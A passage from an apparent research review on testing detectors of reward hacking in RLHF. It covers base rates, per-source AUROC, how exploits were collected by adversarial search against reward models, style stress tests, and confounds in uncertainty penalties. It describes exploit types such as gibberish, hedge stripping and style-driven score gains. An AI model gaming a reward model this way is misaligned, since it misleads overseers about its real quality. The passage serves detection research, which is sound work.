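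Precision also depends on how common exploits are. *RH-Detect* (2026), a reward-hacking detection benchmark, tested six language models as detectors. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, flagged 35.3% of the benign responses at the threshold shared by all six. If one response in ten were an exploit, at most 24% of the responses flagged by a detector with that false-positive rate would be exploits, even if it caught every exploit.

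### Comparisons within prompts and sources

Uncertainty and distance vary with the prompt. If the preference data contain little about tax law, both good and bad answers to tax questions may look unusual. If the policy also exploits the reward model more on such questions, a detector that responds only to the topic will appear to detect exploits.

*RH-Detect* identifies the same problem with sources of data. AUROC, a common summary of a detector's performance, is the probability that a random exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a random benign response, with ties counting half. Suppose 90% of the responses from one source are exploits, compared with 10% from another source of the same size. A detector that gives every response from the first source the same high score and every response from the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90 when the sources are pooled. Within each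 source, its AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. *RH-Detect* therefore reports both the pooled AUROC and the average AUROC per source. The best three models reached a pooled AUROC of 0.96.

Afrin and Shihab cite a similar finding about judges from Landesberg (2026), who audited best-of-4 selection on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. A judge's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated how useful it was for choosing between responses to the same prompt, because most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts.

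*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to a matched test by comparing 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with a proxy reward above 0.85. The mean proxy reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones, so the reward model hardly separated the groups. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave the genuine responses a mean score of 0.78 and the exploitative ones 0.34. The "Auditor", a detector that uses the reward model's internal representations, estimated the probability that each response was genuine. Its mean estimate was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones.

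The reward model's representations evidently contain information about exploitation that its score does not reflect. The exploits may still not be outliers, since a classifier can separate two equally common kinds of text and the comparison does not measure distance from the preference data. If a different model wrote the genuine responses, the Auditor may also have learned to recognize some of that model's style.

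The Auditor's mean probabilities don't give a detection rate either. If its probabilities were all 0 or 1, it would flag 11% of genuine responses and 79% of exploits. Its precision would then be 88% in this balanced set, but 44% if only one response in ten were an exploit.

*U-Space* (2026) pairs hacked responses with control responses to the same tasks. For each of 70 pairs, it takes the difference between a language model's activations at the end of the two responses, then averages these differences and finds the vocabulary closest to the average. The words for Gemma 4 included "ironic" and "bizarre", and those for Magistral 1.1 included "joke" and "fake". In all three language models tested, a detector built this way also separated responses that used cheating methods not used to build it.

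The vocabulary suggests that these models represent the hacked responses as odd. But they are general language models, not the reward models being exploited, and the hacking methods may have been conspicuous. Subtler methods might not produce the same words.

### How the exploits were collected

A test can also settle its answer in advance through the way it collects exploits. The clearest case is a search that rewards disagreement between reward models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to attack a target reward model $R_1$ with the help of a second model $R_2$. As long as a response scored above the SFT policy's average on $R_1$, its reward was

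$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y).$$

With $\lambda$ set to 8, 10 or 12, this search mostly looks for responses that $R_2$ scores very low. For example, suppose $\lambda = 10$ and each model's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response that gets 0.5 from the first model and −3 from $R_2$ has a search objective of 30.5, while one that gets 3.5 and 0 has an objective of only 3.5, even though the two models' scores differ by 3.5 in both cases.

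Bukharin and colleagues then kept only responses for which this measure was at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average on SFT samples. Every response in the final set is therefore uncertain, so the set proves that such exploits exist but can't show what share of exploits are uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that their search may miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

In a simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the search had a 99.3% success rate. An attack counted as successful if the target ranked it above a comparison response and the gold model ranked it below. Under a stricter test, which required a gold reward far below the SFT average, the rate was 92.9%. With equal weights on $R_1$ and $R_2$, the strict rate fell to 16.4%, so disagreement alone predicted very bad responses much less well than a low score from $R_2$ did.

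The adversarial search against three leading public reward models found responses that repeated the prompt, contained gibberish or lacked punctuation. Ordinary optimization produced fewer obvious failures. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as many steps as gave the best result, and only 8.3% of its responses counted as successful attacks. Many were good answers with small quirks such as excessive formatting. A detector that catches the responses found by the search may still miss exploits that arise in ordinary training.

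The correlation between uncertainty and the gold reward was −0.05 on SFT samples and −0.70 on adversarial ones, while the scores from $R_1$ were similar in both sets. The paper concludes that uncertainty helps predict quality when it is high but is of little help when it is low. However, some of the contrast comes from how the responses were selected. If $R_1$ gave all the adversarial responses the same score, the gap between the models would depend only on $R_2$, and a correlation of −0.70 would just mean that $R_2$ correlated with the gold reward at 0.70.

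Collecting exploits by known patterns has the opposite weakness, because it finds only the faults someone thought to look for. GPT-4's three criteria in the InfoRM experiments are one example. *HARVE* (2026) uses a larger set of named categories and pairs each hacked response with a good one. Eight public reward models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, but one model did so in only 21.4% of "hedge stripping" pairs. A response without hedges may look entirely ordinary, so whether exploits seem unusual can depend largely on the mix of categories in a benchmark.

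Using the detector to label exploits is even worse. Miao and colleagues treat responses with a p-value below 0.01 as reward hacking. That threshold may be useful as an alarm, but if it were also used to label exploits, every exploit would be an outlier by definition.

The choice of judge also affects which exploits enter the sample. A gold model trained on the proxy's data can share the proxy's errors and leave the resulting exploits unlabelled. A judge that shares a pretrained ancestor with the reward model may have a similar problem. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, people judged 83% of the attacks successful and DeepSeek-R1 judged 71% successful, but Llama 405B, which is from the same family as the target, judged only 24% successful. For the two targets from other families, Llama 405B judged 99% and 82% of the attacks successful. Shared errors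 are a plausible explanation, but this is one comparison, and people rated only 50 samples per method.

To get an unbiased sample, researchers can draw responses from the optimized policy without regard to uncertainty, distance or known faults. A judge that played no part in the proxy's training then labels all of them without seeing the detector's output. When exploits are rare, finding enough of them this way requires many labels. Researchers can instead label a larger fraction of the high-scoring responses and correct the totals for the oversampling, as long as they know the sampling rates.

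### Changing the surface and keeping the content

An evaluator stress test changes a surface feature of a response, such as its formatting, while keeping the content the same, and checks whether the score moves. It doesn't measure whether the response is unusual. Afrin and Shihab describe a method of this kind by Akter and colleagues (2026), which uses controlled changes to separate proxy score gains due to better content from gains due to the evaluator's sensitivity to features that a policy can exploit.

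For example, suppose an SFT response scores 1.0 and the optimized policy's response scores 3.0. A researcher rewrites the optimized response in the SFT policy's plain style without changing any of its claims, and the rewritten version scores 1.5. Then

$$\underbrace{3.0-1.0}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{(3.0-1.5)}_{\text{style}} + \underbrace{(1.5-1.0)}_{\text{content}}.$$

Three quarters of the gain came from style. The test would show that the reward model depends on style even if both versions were close to the preference data and every model in an ensemble agreed on each version's score.

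*EST-PRM* (2026) applies the idea to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. It varies the structure of the reasoning while keeping the correctness of the final answer fixed. It also distinguishes this test from uncertainty estimation, which measures how reliable predictions are under natural variation in the data and does not test whether a score stays the same when only the structure changes.

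Bukharin and colleagues used simple rewriting methods as baselines. One replaced words with synonyms and kept the version whose proxy reward rose the most. It succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts in the simulation, but never under the strict criterion. Another rewrote responses in styles such as Shakespearean English and satire, and never succeeded. These were attacks rather than pure stress tests, since success required the gold model to prefer the original. The success rates therefore leave out cases where the reward model is too sensitive to style but the gold model likes both versions equally.

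Stress tests assume that the content stays the same. Removing "may" from "this drug may cause drowsiness" changes the claim, so a different score could be justified. Some surface features also matter to readers. For example, a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. The tests also cover only the features researchers choose to vary, so they share a weakness with collections of known faults.

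A matched comparison can use two versions of a response that share a prompt and content and differ only in the feature under test. If the reward model overrates one version, researchers can check whether that version is also further from the preference data or has a less certain score.

### Why a successful penalty is weaker evidence

If subtracting uncertainty from the reward improves a policy, it is tempting to conclude that exploited responses are uncertain. But the penalty may have worked by slowing optimization. Suppose that the uncertainty $u$ of every response is one fifth of its proxy reward, so it carries no information beyond the score. A penalty of $2.5u$ halves every reward, and the objective becomes

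$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}r\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Doubling this expression doesn't change which policy maximizes it, so the result is the same as training on the original reward with a KL coefficient of $2\lambda$. If the unpenalized policy had passed its peak in gold reward, the penalty could help without identifying any exploits. According to Bukharin and colleagues, earlier work found that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it, which is also what weaker optimization would do.

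Comparing penalized and unpenalized policies at the same KL divergence would remove much of this effect. Another control is to shuffle the penalties among responses to the same prompt with similar proxy rewards. Shuffling keeps the average penalty the same at each reward level but separates each penalty from the response it was computed for. Only a better result with the original penalties than with the shuffled ones would suggest that the uncertainty estimate identifies overrated responses.

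Halving every reward doesn't change the ranking, so the same explanation can't account for gains in best-of-n. A penalty may help there by favouring typical answers, which are often correct for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

Results from retraining the reward model are also hard to interpret. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial responses to the training data, each paired as the rejected response with an above-average SFT response. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. This may be because ordinary optimization exploits some of the same weaknesses as the adversarial search. But the new pairs also teach the reward model to prefer text like the SFT policy's, which could explain the improvement too. A simpler method, which adds random responses from other prompts as bad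 examples, was also a strong baseline, although training was less stable.

Researchers can avoid these ambiguities with a test that requires no further training. They fix a set of responses, measure how out-of-distribution each one looks to the reward model, and check whether that measurement predicts the reward model's error.

### Reading the measurements together

A full test measures three things for each response: its distance from the preference data, the uncertainty of its score, and its gold error, which is how much the reward model overrates it compared with an outside judge. Researchers should choose the cut-offs for "far" and "high" on separate prompts so that they can't adjust them to fit the result.

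The test should report both the share of distant responses that are exploits and the share of exploits that are distant, because the two can support different conclusions. Suppose that 50 of 200 matched high-scoring responses are far from the preference data, and that 30 of those are exploits. Of the 150 nearby responses, 50 are exploits. The exploit rate is 60% among distant responses and 33% among nearby ones, so distance predicts error, consistent with the off-support account. But a filter that removed every distant response would still miss 50 of the 80 exploits.

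The earlier table of four cases covered only exploited responses. The table below adds responses that the proxy scores correctly, because a signal equally common in both groups doesn't identify exploitation.

| Distance from preference data | Uncertainty | Gold error | Off-support account | Shared-error account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | High | Large | Fits: coverage is thin and the uncertainty estimate reflects it | Counts against it, since the error is not a confident one |
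| Far | Low | Large | Fits, although the uncertainty estimate misses the problem | Also fits if several reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction |
| Near | High | Large | Counts against it, unless the distance measure overlooks a local gap in the data | Counts against it; noisy labels or errors peculiar to one model are more likely |
| Near | Low | Large | Counts against it | Fits, especially if independently trained reward models make the same error |
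| Far | High or low | Small | Weakens it if such responses are as common as distant exploits at the same proxy reward | Little bearing |
| Near | High | Small | Little bearing; the uncertainty is a false alarm | Little bearing |
| Near | Low | Small | Expected where coverage is good | Expected where the labels are sound |
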